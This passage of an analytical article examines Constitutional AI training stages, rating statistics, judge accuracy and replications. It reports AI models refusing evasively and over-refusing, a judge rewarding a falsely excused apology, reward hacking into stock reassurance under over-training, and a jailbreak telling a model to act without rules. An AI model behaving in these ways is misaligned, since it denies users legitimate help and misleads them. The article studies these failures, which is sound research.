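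The article gives no value for SL-CAI. Bai and colleagues set SL-CAI's scores to zero in their graph of progress during training. If the article's readings use the same zero point, the RL stage added about 120 points of harmlessness and 110 of helpfulness, and human raters would prefer the finished model to SL-CAI about two times in three on either measure. This is the best available estimate of how much the RL stage improved raters' judgments of the model, but it depends on the article's reading of a graph and on a guess about the zero point.

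Under the same guess, HH RLHF would be about level with SL-CAI on harmlessness, but the paper's text ranks HH RLHF higher. The choice of snapshot may explain the discrepancy. Both human-feedback models lost harmlessness points later in their RL runs, so a final HH RLHF snapshot could score near SL-CAI even if an earlier one scored well above it.

Anthropic (2023) later described constitutional RL as "both more helpful and more harmless than standard RLHF". The ratings support the harmlessness claim well. The helpfulness claim is weaker, because a 10-point lead over HH RLHF is very small and the helpful-only model, which was also trained with standard RLHF, scored higher. The claim also doesn't address what the RL stage adds to the supervised stage.

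### How precise the ratings are

To turn choices into scores, Bai and colleagues followed the April procedure. If model A wins $N_A$ comparisons against model B and loses $N_B$, the log-likelihood of those results is

$$\log P(N_A,N_B)=-N_A\log\big(1+e^{\,r_B-r_A}\big)-N_B\log\big(1+e^{\,r_A-r_B}\big)$$

where $r$ is a model's Elo score divided by about 174. The uncertainty of the fitted scores depends on how sharply this quantity peaks. With $N$ comparisons and a win probability of $p$, the standard error of the gap $r_A-r_B$ is roughly

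$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

Each comparison in the 2022 ratings involved two snapshots, so if the 8,135 harmlessness comparisons were spread evenly, each of the 24 snapshots took part in about 680. If the models were evenly matched and the opponents' scores were known exactly, the formula gives a rough standard error of 0.077, or about 13 Elo points. The same calculation for helpfulness gives about 12 points.

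Because both snapshots' scores are uncertain, the gap between them has a standard error of about 19 points on harmlessness and 17 on helpfulness, which gives 95% margins of error of about 37 and 33 points. A harmlessness gap of 120 points is far too large to be sampling error. A 10-point helpfulness gap between RL-CAI and HH RLHF could easily be noise, and the 35-point gap between RL-CAI and the helpful-only model is borderline. The "slight" effects of the reasoning judge may also be noise.

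These margins are probably too narrow, because the comparisons may not have been spread evenly and a worker's choices within the same conversation aren't independent. For example, if each conversation contained four choices with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the standard errors would grow by almost 40%, but the 120-point gap would still be clear.

The scores also rely heavily on indirect comparisons. The 24 snapshots form 276 possible pairs, so an even spread would give fewer than 30 harmlessness comparisons per pair. With so few, the standard error for one pair would be over 60 points, and most of the evidence about SL-CAI and RL-CAI would come from how each did against other models. This works if preferences add up along a single scale, but Bai and colleagues warned in April that they may not. If A beats B by two preference-model points and B beats C by two, A might beat C by less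 than four. A large gap calculated from smaller ones could therefore be overstated, although this is unlikely to reverse the order.

### What else changed between SL-CAI and RL-CAI

RL-CAI's higher harmlessness score doesn't prove that AI feedback caused the improvement, because the RL stage also added human comparisons on helpfulness, nearly a million new prompts and much more training.

The judge's principles also included warnings against preachy and accusatory answers, which the requests for critiques and revisions lacked. Some of RL-CAI's advantage might therefore come from better instructions. The workers might have liked the supervised model's answers more if its revision requests had included the same warnings.

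The helpful-only model is a partial check on the effect of the extra prompts and training. Bai and colleagues used the same prompts and training settings for all their RL runs, so this model trained on the same red-team prompts as RL-CAI, but its preference model learned only from human judgments of helpfulness. The helpful-only model's harmlessness score fell later in the run, which Bai and colleagues attributed to a growing willingness to help with dangerous tasks. More prompts and more reinforcement learning evidently don't make a model harmless when the labels reward only helpfulness.

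This makes the AI harm labels the most likely cause of RL-CAI's gain in harmlessness. The comparison is imperfect because the helpful-only model started from a pretrained model, while RL-CAI started from SL-CAI. A cleaner test would train a second model from SL-CAI, using a preference model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons. Any difference in harmlessness between this second model and RL-CAI would then come from the AI labels.

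The human labels are the natural explanation for RL-CAI's apparent gain of about 110 helpfulness points over SL-CAI, since the judge's principles mostly concerned harm and SL-CAI had no preference training. Ordinary RLHF produces similar gains. InstructGPT, for example, outperformed OpenAI's imitation-only model.

### The experiments that would have separated the stages

Even if the AI labels caused the gain in harmlessness, the supervised stage might have achieved the same result with more training. Four rounds of revision on the 491,142 extra red-team prompts from the RL stage would have produced nearly two million more training examples. Bai and colleagues could have fine-tuned a model on these and had workers compare it with RL-CAI, but the paper reports no such run.

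"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes four versions of SL-CAI, trained on one, two, three and four rounds of revisions. It doesn't report human ratings of these versions, which would have shown whether workers notice the benefit of further revisions, and therefore whether the supervised stage had any room left to improve.

The opposite experiment, using AI harm labels without a supervised stage, is also missing, so the 2022 ratings can't show whether the supervised stage was necessary or just convenient.

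### Constitutional RL without the supervised stage

Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). They tested whether one broad principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a list of specific ones. They left out the supervised stage to keep the comparison simple. Every run started from a helpful-only model of 175 billion parameters that had completed 250 steps of reinforcement learning, and continued for another 500.

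Three runs used the same prompts and differed in the preference model:

| Run | AI comparisons | Human helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---:|
| Ordinary constitution | 97,706 on harmful requests, using the 2022 principles | 97,706 |
| Good for humanity, with helpfulness data | 97,706 on traits such as a stated desire for power | 97,706 |
| Good for humanity, AI labels only | The same 97,706 on traits | 0 |

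Kundu and colleagues call the model from the first run RL-CAI, although it had no supervised constitutional stage. Crowdworkers rated snapshots from each run against the common starting point, whose Elo scores were set to zero.

The good-for-humanity run with helpfulness data became more helpful and more harmless during training. It ended about as helpful as the ordinary constitutional run and nearly as harmless, although its preference model was not trained on comparisons specifically about harmful requests. Constitutional RL can therefore improve human-rated harmlessness without a supervised stage, at least in a large model that already follows instructions.

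Kundu and colleagues addressed the exploration problem differently. They sampled the pairs of answers for the judge from partly trained helpful-only models, whose answers vary more than those of fully trained models, so the two answers in a pair are more likely to differ meaningfully. A large model stopped early in its helpfulness training may already produce enough good refusals for the judge to compare. In 2022, the supervised stage was used to get the model to produce them. It is unknown whether the 52-billion-parameter models of 2022 would have produced enough without that stage.

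The run whose preference model was trained only on AI labels is the closest to a direct test of AI feedback. After 250 steps, workers judged the model from this run to be as harmless as the ordinary constitutional model. This supports the view that AI labels can produce the harmlessness gain without human labels.

With further training, however, the AI-only model became steadily less helpful. Its harmlessness rating also fell, because it had grown evasive and the workers had been told to penalise evasiveness. The run with helpfulness data didn't have this problem, and Kundu and colleagues suggest that the lack of such data caused the decline. This is plausible, but the runs differed in one other way. In the run with helpfulness data, they also rounded the AI's soft labels to match the human labels, which record only a winner and a loser.

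If this explanation is right, the human helpfulness labels in the 2022 RL stage made RL-CAI useful and also protected its harmlessness score, which depended partly on whether the workers found the refusals evasive. The helpfulness and harmlessness labels then can't be neatly separated by which quality they improve.

Kundu and colleagues' ratings show that constitutional RL can work without the supervised stage. But because they didn't train a matching model that began with that stage, their ratings can't be used to tell how many RL steps it would have saved or whether it would have made the finished assistant better. The results also don't transfer directly to the 2022 models, which were less than a third of the size and, in RL-CAI's case, started from a model that had learned only by imitation.

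## What automatic harm scores found at each stage

Crowdworkers rated only whole assistants. Bai and colleagues used automatic measures to test the revised answers that SL-CAI learned from and the AI verdicts that trained RL-CAI's preference model. They used another automatic measure to track harmfulness during the RL runs. Their paper mostly gives the direction of these results in the text and shows their sizes in graphs.

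### Scores for successive revisions

Bai and colleagues tested whether repeated revision helped by scoring the helpful-only model's first answers to a set of red-team prompts, then each round of revisions. They used three preference models, one trained on human comparisons of harmlessness, one on comparisons of helpfulness, and one on both. The harmlessness and combined scores rose with every round, but the helpfulness score fell.

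The fall in helpfulness is less worrying than it sounds, because every prompt in this test was an attempt to get something harmful out of the model. Refusing to give shoplifting tips, for example, is less helpful to the person asking than giving them. The test doesn't measure how revision affects ordinary answers, which the method never revises.

The steady rise in harmlessness is harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues read the revisions and found that the first almost always removed most of the harm, while later ones helped less obviously. In the grocery-store theft sample, the second revision only added that food banks could "help cover the cost of groceries". The third added that theft hurts other people and ended with a plea not to commit a crime. The worked examples in the prompt may have contributed to such light editing, because in two of the five, the critique identifies no problems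 and the revision repeats the original answer word for word.

The average could still rise if later rounds fixed the few answers that the first round had missed. But the preference models may also be unreliable at high scores. In April, Bai and colleagues found that their preference models became less accurate when both answers had high scores. They explained that good answers are harder to tell apart, that the training data contained few of them, and that their scores lie close together. Converting a score gap into a win rate is doubtful when both answers are already harmless. In their December paper, they therefore recommend interpreting the later gains cautiously.

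Repeated revision doesn't remove all the harm from newer models' answers either. *Statutory AI* (2026) compares the constitutional method with a version based on legal norms. Its constitutional arm used four rounds of critique and revision on 1,000 prompts, without any training. Two AI judges, one of them GPT-5, then assessed whether the revised answers had reduced the harm while staying useful. Between 14.5% and 42.8% of the answers failed, depending on the model and the judge. For one model, the two judges' failure rates for the same answers were 29.5% and 42.8%.

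### More principles didn't raise the score

Extra principles hardly affected the harmlessness scores, unlike further revisions. Bai and colleagues write in a figure caption that the extra principles made the revisions more diverse, but they say in the main text that they did not measure this.

In a later study, *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used preference training on two copies of a version of Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy using all 58 principles in their version of Anthropic's constitution and the other using only 15, which they had selected statistically to avoid redundancy. Both copies learned from pairs of answers through odds ratio preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The experiment did not use revised answers or reinforcement learning.

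| Safety test | Starting model | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Refusing misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and exaggerated safety is another name for over-refusal. The shorter list did better on two of the three tests and slightly worse on the other. This suggests that a long list isn't necessary, but it doesn't prove that fewer principles are better, because there was only one model per list and the 15 principles were chosen for their quality.

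Kyrychenko and colleagues also had another copy of Llama-3-8B compare the trained models' answers with the starting model's, using each of the 58 principles. On average across the principles, it chose the trained models' answers only about 46% of the time. The training therefore seemed to make the models clearly better on the safety tests but slightly worse when an AI judged their answers against the constitution itself.

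### Whether the critique matters

Bai and colleagues tested whether the model could skip the critique and go straight to a rewrite, which would take less computation in the supervised stage. They scored the revisions from both methods with a harmlessness preference model. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first. For large models, the two methods scored about the same, with critiqued revisions very slightly ahead.

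This fits the poor quality of many critiques, even from the 52-billion-parameter model. In the theft sample, the first critique correctly identifies the practical advice as a problem, but adds that stealing cheap items such as candy could harm lower-income communities. The revision doesn't address this second criticism and is still a good answer. A large model can probably do without the critique because the revision request already includes an instruction to remove anything harmful. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect, and because they might help with subtler harms.

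A poor critique can do more damage with smaller models. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 90 harmful requests. They first disabled the models' refusals by suppressing a single direction in their internal activity, so that any improvement would come from the critique and revision. The two models based on Llama improved most. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Llama-3.1 often identified the harm but kept the content and added a warning.

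Disabling refusals had also damaged some of the models, so this comparison doesn't isolate their ability to criticise themselves. Qwen-2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgments fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing. Chacón Menke and Tan found that it almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong, but it could still identify harmful situations in multiple-choice questions. The RL stage also uses multiple-choice questions, so a model too weak to write useful critiques might still be a passable judge.

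### A good revision doesn't guarantee a good model

The revision scores above are all for text that a model wrote with access to its earlier draft and usually a critique. SL-CAI has to answer in one step without either, including on prompts that had no revised answer in its training data.

Even perfect imitation wouldn't match the score of the final revisions, because SL-CAI trains on the revisions from every round. If $h_k$ is the average harmlessness score after round $k$, a model that reproduced its revised training answers in their exact proportions would score

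$$\frac{h_1+h_2+h_3+h_4}{4}$$

on those prompts. This is lower than $h_4$ whenever the scores rise from round to round. The fourth revision is only a quarter of what the model learns from on harmful requests, so a gain of one point in that round would add only a quarter of a point to the target.

Training can also fail in ways that revision scores don't predict. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) describes training Llama 3-8B through both stages, using the model's own final revisions as supervised targets. The model became less harmful but showed signs of model collapse, a deterioration that can follow when a model trains on its own output. The paper attributes the deterioration to the poor quality of the small model's revisions. A harmlessness score could easily miss it, because a clumsy or repetitive refusal is still harmless.

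### How accurate the judge was

On the 438 test pairs that Bai and colleagues used, larger judge models were more accurate, and written reasoning improved their accuracy further. In April, the researchers' best preference model had chosen correctly on 86% of the 221 older pairs, and another team had reported a human average of 75%. By December, language models scored well above 90% on those pairs.

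Anthropic's researchers wrote the pairs in this test and decided which answers were correct, so the test measures agreement with them. It also covers helpfulness and honesty as well as harm. A model that beats the human average on it is therefore not necessarily a better judge of harm than people are.

The pairs that the judge labels for training are probably harder. Both answers come from SL-CAI, so they're likely to resemble each other more than two answers written to illustrate a difference. The April results suggest how much this matters. On about 320 pairs of model-written answers, the preference model that scored 86% on the handwritten pairs agreed with Anthropic's researchers only slightly more often than the crowdworkers, who agreed with them about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues suspected that this sample was unusually difficult, but the gap is large.

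If a judge chooses correctly with probability $q$ on some kind of pair, and its mistakes are random, a preference model trained on its plain choices ideally learns the same score gap as it would from a soft label of $q$. That gap is about 2.2 points for a judge that is right 90% of the time and 0.5 points for one that is right 63% of the time. Random mistakes weaken the signal without reversing it, so an imperfect judge can still be useful. But if the judge usually prefers the worse answer on a certain topic, $q$ falls below one half, the gap becomes negative, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant in the wrong direction. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes are random or consistent.

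Bai and colleagues ran two other tests of whether language models recognise harm. In the first, the model classified the assistant's behaviour as harmful or not in each of 254 conversations, half of them harmful. In the second, it assigned one of nine labels to each of 287 harmful conversations. Larger models did better, and on the first test both worked examples and written reasoning helped. But the first test left out borderline cases, where a judge is most likely to go wrong, because it used only conversations that both the original crowdworker and an independent reviewer had given the lowest or highest possible harm rating.

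### How far to trust the judge's confidence

Bai and colleagues found the judge reasonably well calibrated on their handwritten test pairs. A calibration check groups the pairs by the probability the judge assigned and compares each group's average probability with the share of correct choices.

The calibration test could detect gross overconfidence, such as the near-certain labels that follow written reasoning, but it was too small to detect a modest bias. Even if all 438 pairs were spread evenly over ten groups, each group would contain about 44, and a judge with a true accuracy of 75% could easily score anywhere between 62% and 88% on a group that size. Good calibration on handwritten pairs also does not guarantee good calibration on SL-CAI's answers.

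### The harmfulness score from 0 to 4

Revision scores and judge accuracy measure the inputs to training. To evaluate the trained assistants, Bai and colleagues used a harm score based on Anthropic's earlier red-teaming work. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to make a model behave badly. After each one, the worker rated their own success from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

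For the constitutional AI experiments, the researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict this kind of rating from a whole conversation. Its loss is the squared difference between the prediction $\hat s(c)$ for conversation $c$ and the worker's rating $s$, and the prediction that minimises it is the expected rating:

$$\hat s(c)=\mathbb{E}[\,s\mid c\,]$$

Because the original ratings bunch at 0 and 4, a score of 1 could equally mean that an answer is mildly harmful or that one worker in four would rate the attack a complete success and the other three a complete failure.

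Bai and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each of 64 held-out red-team prompts at various points in each RL run and averaged the harm scores. RL-CAI became progressively less harmful during training, whether or not its judge wrote out its reasoning. HH RLHF also became less harmful, while the helpful-only model became more harmful.

RL-CAI's curve is the most direct automatic evidence of what the second stage adds. It starts at SL-CAI, so the whole decline in harm score happened during reinforcement learning, measured with the same prompts and scorer throughout. This decline and the helpful-only model's rise are consistent with the crowdworkers' Elo ratings.

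The scorer also has an advantage over a preference model, because none of the RL runs used its scores for training. Ganguli and colleagues had seen how much this can matter. A harmlessness preference model rated their larger RLHF assistants as harder to provoke, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The researchers pointed out that they had trained the RLHF assistants to maximise that preference model's score.

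However, the scorer's accuracy depends on the ratings it was trained on. Bai and colleagues warn that workers may have used the scale differently, and there is good evidence that they did. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations again and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the reviewers and the original worker was 0.32, and rose only to 0.49 when the scale was reduced to success or failure. About 50 of the 324 workers also produced about 80% of the conversations, so the scorer may largely reflect the standards of a small group.

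A scorer that is consistently too strict or too lenient would still rank the snapshots correctly. An error that depends on the style of the answer is more serious. The original ratings came from conversations with older models, so the scorer might misjudge the long, explained refusals that constitutional training encourages.

The score's precision is also limited because there are only 64 prompts, although sampling 256 answers gives a reliable average for each one. On a scale from 0 to 4, the standard deviation between prompts can't be much more than 2, so if the prompts were a random sample, the standard error of a snapshot's average would be at most about $2/\sqrt{64}=0.25$. Comparisons between snapshots should be more precise because they use the same prompts. But the researchers picked the prompts by hand, so an error estimate can't measure how well they represent other attacks.

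The score also doesn't measure how a model refuses. A red-teamer fails equally whether the model says "I can't answer that" or thoughtfully explains its refusal. This probably explains why HH RLHF kept improving on this measure while its harmlessness Elo score fell late in training, when workers were marking it down for evasiveness. For the same reason, the score can't show whether an over-trained RL-CAI model has become preachy.

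## Evasive refusals and which stage removed them

One of Bai and colleagues' main aims for constitutional AI was an assistant that is "never evasive", meaning that it still refuses unethical requests but always engages with the person and explains why. A model that just ends the conversation is unhelpful and doesn't explain its reasoning. They also hoped to greatly scale up automated red teaming, and feared that intensive training for harmlessness would produce a model that refuses everything if evasion were allowed. They concede in a footnote that evasion might be a virtue in some contexts.

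### How the earlier assistant learned to evade

The April 2022 assistant learned to be evasive because crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages. The design of the red-teaming task probably made this worse. At each turn the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that one. This helped test how far people could push the models, but it produced lopsided training data. A conversation had about four comparisons, and by the later ones the worker had often steered the assistant into harmful replies, so the "better" reply was only the less harmful of two. Bai and colleagues concluded that beyond the first turn, their models learned what to avoid but never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request looks like.

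The preference model's training data contained few examples of what the researchers called "hostage negotiation", in which the assistant explains what is wrong with a request and perhaps talks the person out of it. The model therefore had little basis for rewarding such replies. The April scores fit this account. On red-team prompts, the trained assistant's average score was in the upper tail of the scores for the comparison data, while its helpfulness score was well within the normal range. A curt refusal was probably enough to reach that upper tail, where the data didn't show how to do better.

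In early versions of the experiment, workers had to try to get a model to behave badly while choosing its least harmful reply. Some found this confusing and made mistakes. Bai and colleagues planned to try again with clearer instructions.

The researchers could also adjust how evasive a model was by changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in training. They could produce models that avoided every sensitive subject or models that almost always engaged. Some replies fell in between. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, the April assistant said it had no opinion, then described American law and answered yes. But giving harmlessness less weight generally made models more willing to help with harmful requests, and constitutional AI was meant to weaken that link.

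### Revised answers before any reinforcement learning

Bai and colleagues inspected the revised answers, which the helpful-only model wrote before the RL stage began, and found them "rarely evasive." They credit critique and revision with addressing the earlier assistant's evasiveness.

The wording of the revision requests explains only part of this. Four of the 16 require more than a bare refusal, such as politely addressing the user's harmful assumptions or replying as a caring friend would. Most of the other 12 are instructions to remove harmful content, which "I can't answer that" would satisfy.

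The worked examples in the prompt probably helped more. In one, the assistant has told a user how to burn down a house for the insurance money. In the revision, the assistant apologises for agreeing to help, advises against the plan and says arson is a serious crime. None of the five examples contains a bare refusal. The choice of teacher may matter too, because the helpful-only model had never trained on the red-teaming comparisons and so hadn't learned to be evasive from them.

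"Rarely evasive" describes the training examples, not SL-CAI itself. A model trained to imitate hundreds of thousands of explained refusals should mostly explain its own refusals, but the paper includes no samples from SL-CAI to confirm this.

The paper comes closest to a comparison by stage when it prints several models' replies to a question about stealing from a grocery store. HH RLHF answers, "I'm sorry. I won't respond". In two sentences, the first revision advises against theft and suggests sources of help. The finished RL-CAI model's five-sentence reply mentions the harm to store employees, suggests getting a job or asking loved ones for help, and offers support. The first revision already engaged with the question instead of evading it, and the RL model's reply is mainly longer, warmer and sterner.

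### Samples from the finished model

Bai and colleagues describe RL-CAI, the model produced by the RL stage, as "virtually never evasive", a claim that also rests on samples. Their appendix compares how HH RLHF and the version of RL-CAI whose judge reasoned in writing reply to 16 prompts. HH RLHF refuses seven of them in one line, though not all seven called for a refusal; one asks why prisons are full of Black and Brown people. When asked why it's important to eat socks after meditating, HH RLHF replies that it "did not quite understand". RL-CAI engages with all 16 prompts.

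The contrast with HH RLHF is striking, but 16 prompts can't establish "virtually never". Even if they were a random sample, zero evasive replies would be compatible with a true rate as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/16}\approx 17\%$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. The researchers presumably read many more replies than they printed.

Neither the main text nor the appendices contain a measured rate of evasive refusals for any model, or a direct comparison of SL-CAI with RL-CAI on evasiveness. Such a comparison would have been cheap. For the harm score, Bai and colleagues had already sampled 16,384 answers from each snapshot. To tell an evasion rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$ with 80% probability, one needs roughly

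$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent replies from each model. For rates of 5% and 1%, that is about 280.

The supervised stage therefore seems to have removed most of the evasion, though the evidence is weak. If SL-CAI was as rarely evasive as the answers it imitated, the RL stage had little evasion left to remove. RL may have reduced evasion from "rarely" to "virtually never", but those phrases describe texts written by different models under different conditions, and nobody counted the evasive answers in either set.

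### What the new rating instruction did to the scores

The harmlessness Elo scores can't show which stage removed evasive refusals, because they combine harm with style. In April, workers chose the more harmless reply, but the December instruction added that they should choose the less evasive reply when both were equally harmless.

Take HH RLHF against the helpful-only model. Suppose both replies are equally harmless in a share $t$ of comparisons. Let $h$ be HH RLHF's win rate when one reply is more harmful, and $s$ its win rate when neither is. Its overall win rate is then

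$$W=(1-t)\,h+t\,s$$

The new instruction changes $s$. With invented but plausible values of $t=0.4$ and $h=0.95$, and with workers slightly favouring curt refusals in tied cases ($s=0.6$), HH RLHF wins 81% of comparisons and leads by about 250 Elo points. If the instruction lowers $s$ to 0.2, HH RLHF wins 65% and leads by about 110 points, although neither model has become more or less harmful.

Bai and colleagues attribute HH RLHF's narrower lead in December to this instruction. But the workers had also changed, from people recruited mainly through Upwork and Mechanical Turk to workers from Surge AI, and the underlying models were new. Nobody tested how much of the narrowing came from the instruction alone.

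HH RLHF's decline late in its training run is easier to interpret, since the change of workers between the two papers can't explain a fall within one set of tests. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model became increasingly evasive on red-team prompts, as its older labels had probably taught it to, and therefore lost points under the new instruction. The automatic harm score kept improving during the decline, which supports this account.

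The instruction also complicates the comparison between RL-CAI and SL-CAI. If both models usually explain their refusals, workers choosing between two harmless replies were mostly picking the better-written explanation. Part of RL-CAI's harmlessness lead could therefore come from better refusals rather than fewer harmful answers, although RL-CAI also had a better harm score than SL-CAI.

### Over-training produced harshness and stock reassurance

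When Bai and colleagues trained RL-CAI for too long, it responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added the same comforting phrases to most of its replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one over-trained model condemned the idea at some length, then told the user that it was normal to wonder and that they were "valued and worthy exactly as you are".

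The preference model's score was a reasonable guide to good replies until the assistant had trained against it for too long. The researchers call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. A kind phrase or a curt refusal suits almost any red-team prompt, so a model can use either without understanding the question.

The drift penalty would have done little to stop this. In the formula for the best possible model, a phrase that adds $\delta$ to the score becomes more likely, with its odds multiplied by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. These runs used $\beta = 0.001$, so an advantage of only 0.1 points would multiply the odds by $e^{100}$, although a real run stops long before reaching that optimum.

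Bai and colleagues tried three remedies for harsh and formulaic replies. They put warnings in the judge's principles, drew at random from all 16 principles, and used soft or clamped labels. They report that all three seemed to make replies better and more varied, but they describe these improvements as qualitative and don't publish counts of harsh or formulaic replies before and after the changes.

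The remedies evidently didn't remove every stock phrase. "I'm here to support you" appears in four of RL-CAI's 16 replies in the appendix. In one of them, the model responds to "Can you trust Asians?" by objecting to the stereotype and then suggesting therapy, much as the April assistant did.

### A judge that preferred the apology

The RL stage can also bring evasion back. *Constitution or Collapse?*, the attempt to repeat the method with Llama 3-8B, gives an example in which a user remarks that robbing a bank must take nerve and asks who the most effective robbers were that got away with it. After the supervised stage, the model wrote two replies. One says "I'm sorry" and claims that answering would take immense research. The other calls bank robbery a serious crime and says that a robber's success is no reason to celebrate them.

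GPT-4o judged the replies and chose the apology. Its principle was to compare the replies for toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias and to choose the less harmful one.

Neither reply, as printed, is toxic or prejudiced, so the judge had no reason under the principle to prefer the one with an explanation. The apology offers an excuse but is still evasive, because it doesn't identify what is wrong with the question. The excuse is also false, since the model first answered the same question, before any revision, with a list of robbers beginning with John Dillinger. The replication used DPO for its second stage, so this pair would train the model to apologise more and engage less.

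This is only one pair, and *Constitution or Collapse?* prints just the opening of each reply, so the second may have gone on to say something worse. The paper doesn't report how often the judge made this kind of choice. Still, the principle comes word for word from Anthropic's 2022 list, where it was used for about one comparison in 16. None of the 16 principles mentions evasion. Five include being helpful, being thoughtful or answering the user as a criterion, which should usually count against a bare refusal. Bai and colleagues told the human raters to prefer explanations to evasion, but didn't include that instruction in the judge's principles.

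RL-CAI probably avoided becoming evasive for other reasons. If SL-CAI seldom wrote bare refusals, the judge had few chances to reward one. The human helpfulness comparisons also trained the preference model to favour engaged answers. Kundu and colleagues trained a model with AI labels alone, without either safeguard, and it became evasive.

### Refusal style in newer models

Researchers have since begun to count the evasive refusals that Bai and colleagues only described. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to draft an answer, criticise it against a list of principles in the prompt, and then revise it. They first taught the models this format through supervised training on examples written largely by GPT-4.1, then used reinforcement learning to reward revisions that a judge model rated better than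 the draft. Unlike RL-CAI models, these models write out the critique every time they answer, and they can follow principles that weren't in their training data.

Bell and colleagues call a refusal blunt if it contains neither an explanation nor an alternative. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, which received the principles in the prompt either alone or with instructions to critique and revise.

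| Set-up | Refusals | Blunt | Offering an alternative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Principles in the prompt | 3,224 | 18.1% | 66.4% |
| Prompted critique and revision | 3,175 | 14.3% | 72.5% |
| After both training phases | 3,179 | 7.5% | 91.1% |

Training changed how the models refused but hardly changed how often they did. Critique and revision removed about a fifth of the blunt refusals without any training, which fits the view that revision itself reduces evasion. Training then removed almost half of those that remained. Some of that second reduction may reflect length, since the trained models' final answers were about twice as long as those from prompted critique and revision.

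This comparison doesn't include the checkpoint between the two phases, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning. Bell and colleagues do compare the phases for one model, Tulu-3-8B, but on general adherence to the principles. A judge preferred the model's answers to the untrained model's in 78.2% of comparisons after the supervised phase and in 94.7% after both phases. But those figures cover all answers, and a model can follow its principles better without wording its refusals differently.

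Explained refusals have also become common in commercial models, whether or not their developers use constitutional AI. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models from six families and used GPT-5.5 to classify the replies. The models gave no reason in 23% of refusals and appealed to the harm or wrongness of the request in 70%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92%. Only GPT-4o and two older Llama models mostly refused without a reason. Since most of the other models also explained their refusals, Claude's figure isn't evidence that constitutional training in particular produces this behavior. Tests of finished products also can't separate the effects of their training stages.

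The explanations also caused problems. Li and colleagues found that many refusals passed moral judgment on the user's request, including about 40% of those in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Expressions of concern could also be clumsy. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused to explain how to paralyse someone with a knife, then urged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such replies may shame or provoke people, although they didn't test how users react.

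## Open replications on smaller models

Anthropic hasn't released SL-CAI or RL-CAI, so outside researchers can't run the tests missing from the 2022 paper on the original models. They can only repeat the method on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most have used models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and those who tried the whole method replaced the RL stage with DPO. Few of them tested the model on the same prompts after the supervised stage and again after DPO, which is necessary to separate the effects of the two stages.

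### A tie on ten prompts

Other attempts often build on the recipe in Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024). The team had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model with few safeguards, answer about 42,600 red-team prompts from Anthropic's data. The same model then criticised and revised its answers using Anthropic's editing principles. For the supervised stage, the team fine-tuned the pretrained Mistral 7B on half of the revised answers, mixed with UltraChat, a large set of ordinary helpful conversations. They used the other half to make the preference pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

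The constitutional data didn't make the model less helpful. The team measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to 80 two-part questions on everyday tasks, using a scale of 1 to 10. Adding 15% of the constitutional data raised the supervised model's score from about 6.25 to about 6.38, and adding more raised it further. (The post puts that 15% at about 32,000 examples, but 15% of the 21,300 in the supervised half is about 3,200.) The team suspects that the model inherited some skill from Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose answers it was imitating. Scores varied more after DPO, but the team found no evidence of a significant loss.

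The team tested safety by counting how many of ten harmful requests each model handled without producing undesirable content. They repeated the test with a system prompt (a standing instruction) to answer safely, with a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to act as an AI without rules, and with both.

| Model | Plain request | Safety instruction | Jailbreak | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
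| Baseline without constitutional data | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Supervised stage only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Supervised stage and DPO | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |

The baseline had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so the constitutional data probably explains why the other two models scored better. On this test, DPO did not improve on the results of the supervised stage.

A tie was likely however good DPO was. The supervised model already had a perfect score in two of the four conditions, and in the other two the test was too small. Suppose DPO fixes $d$ of the prompts that the supervised model failed and spoils none. If the two models were really equally good, the chance of a split this lopsided in either direction would be

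$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{d}$$

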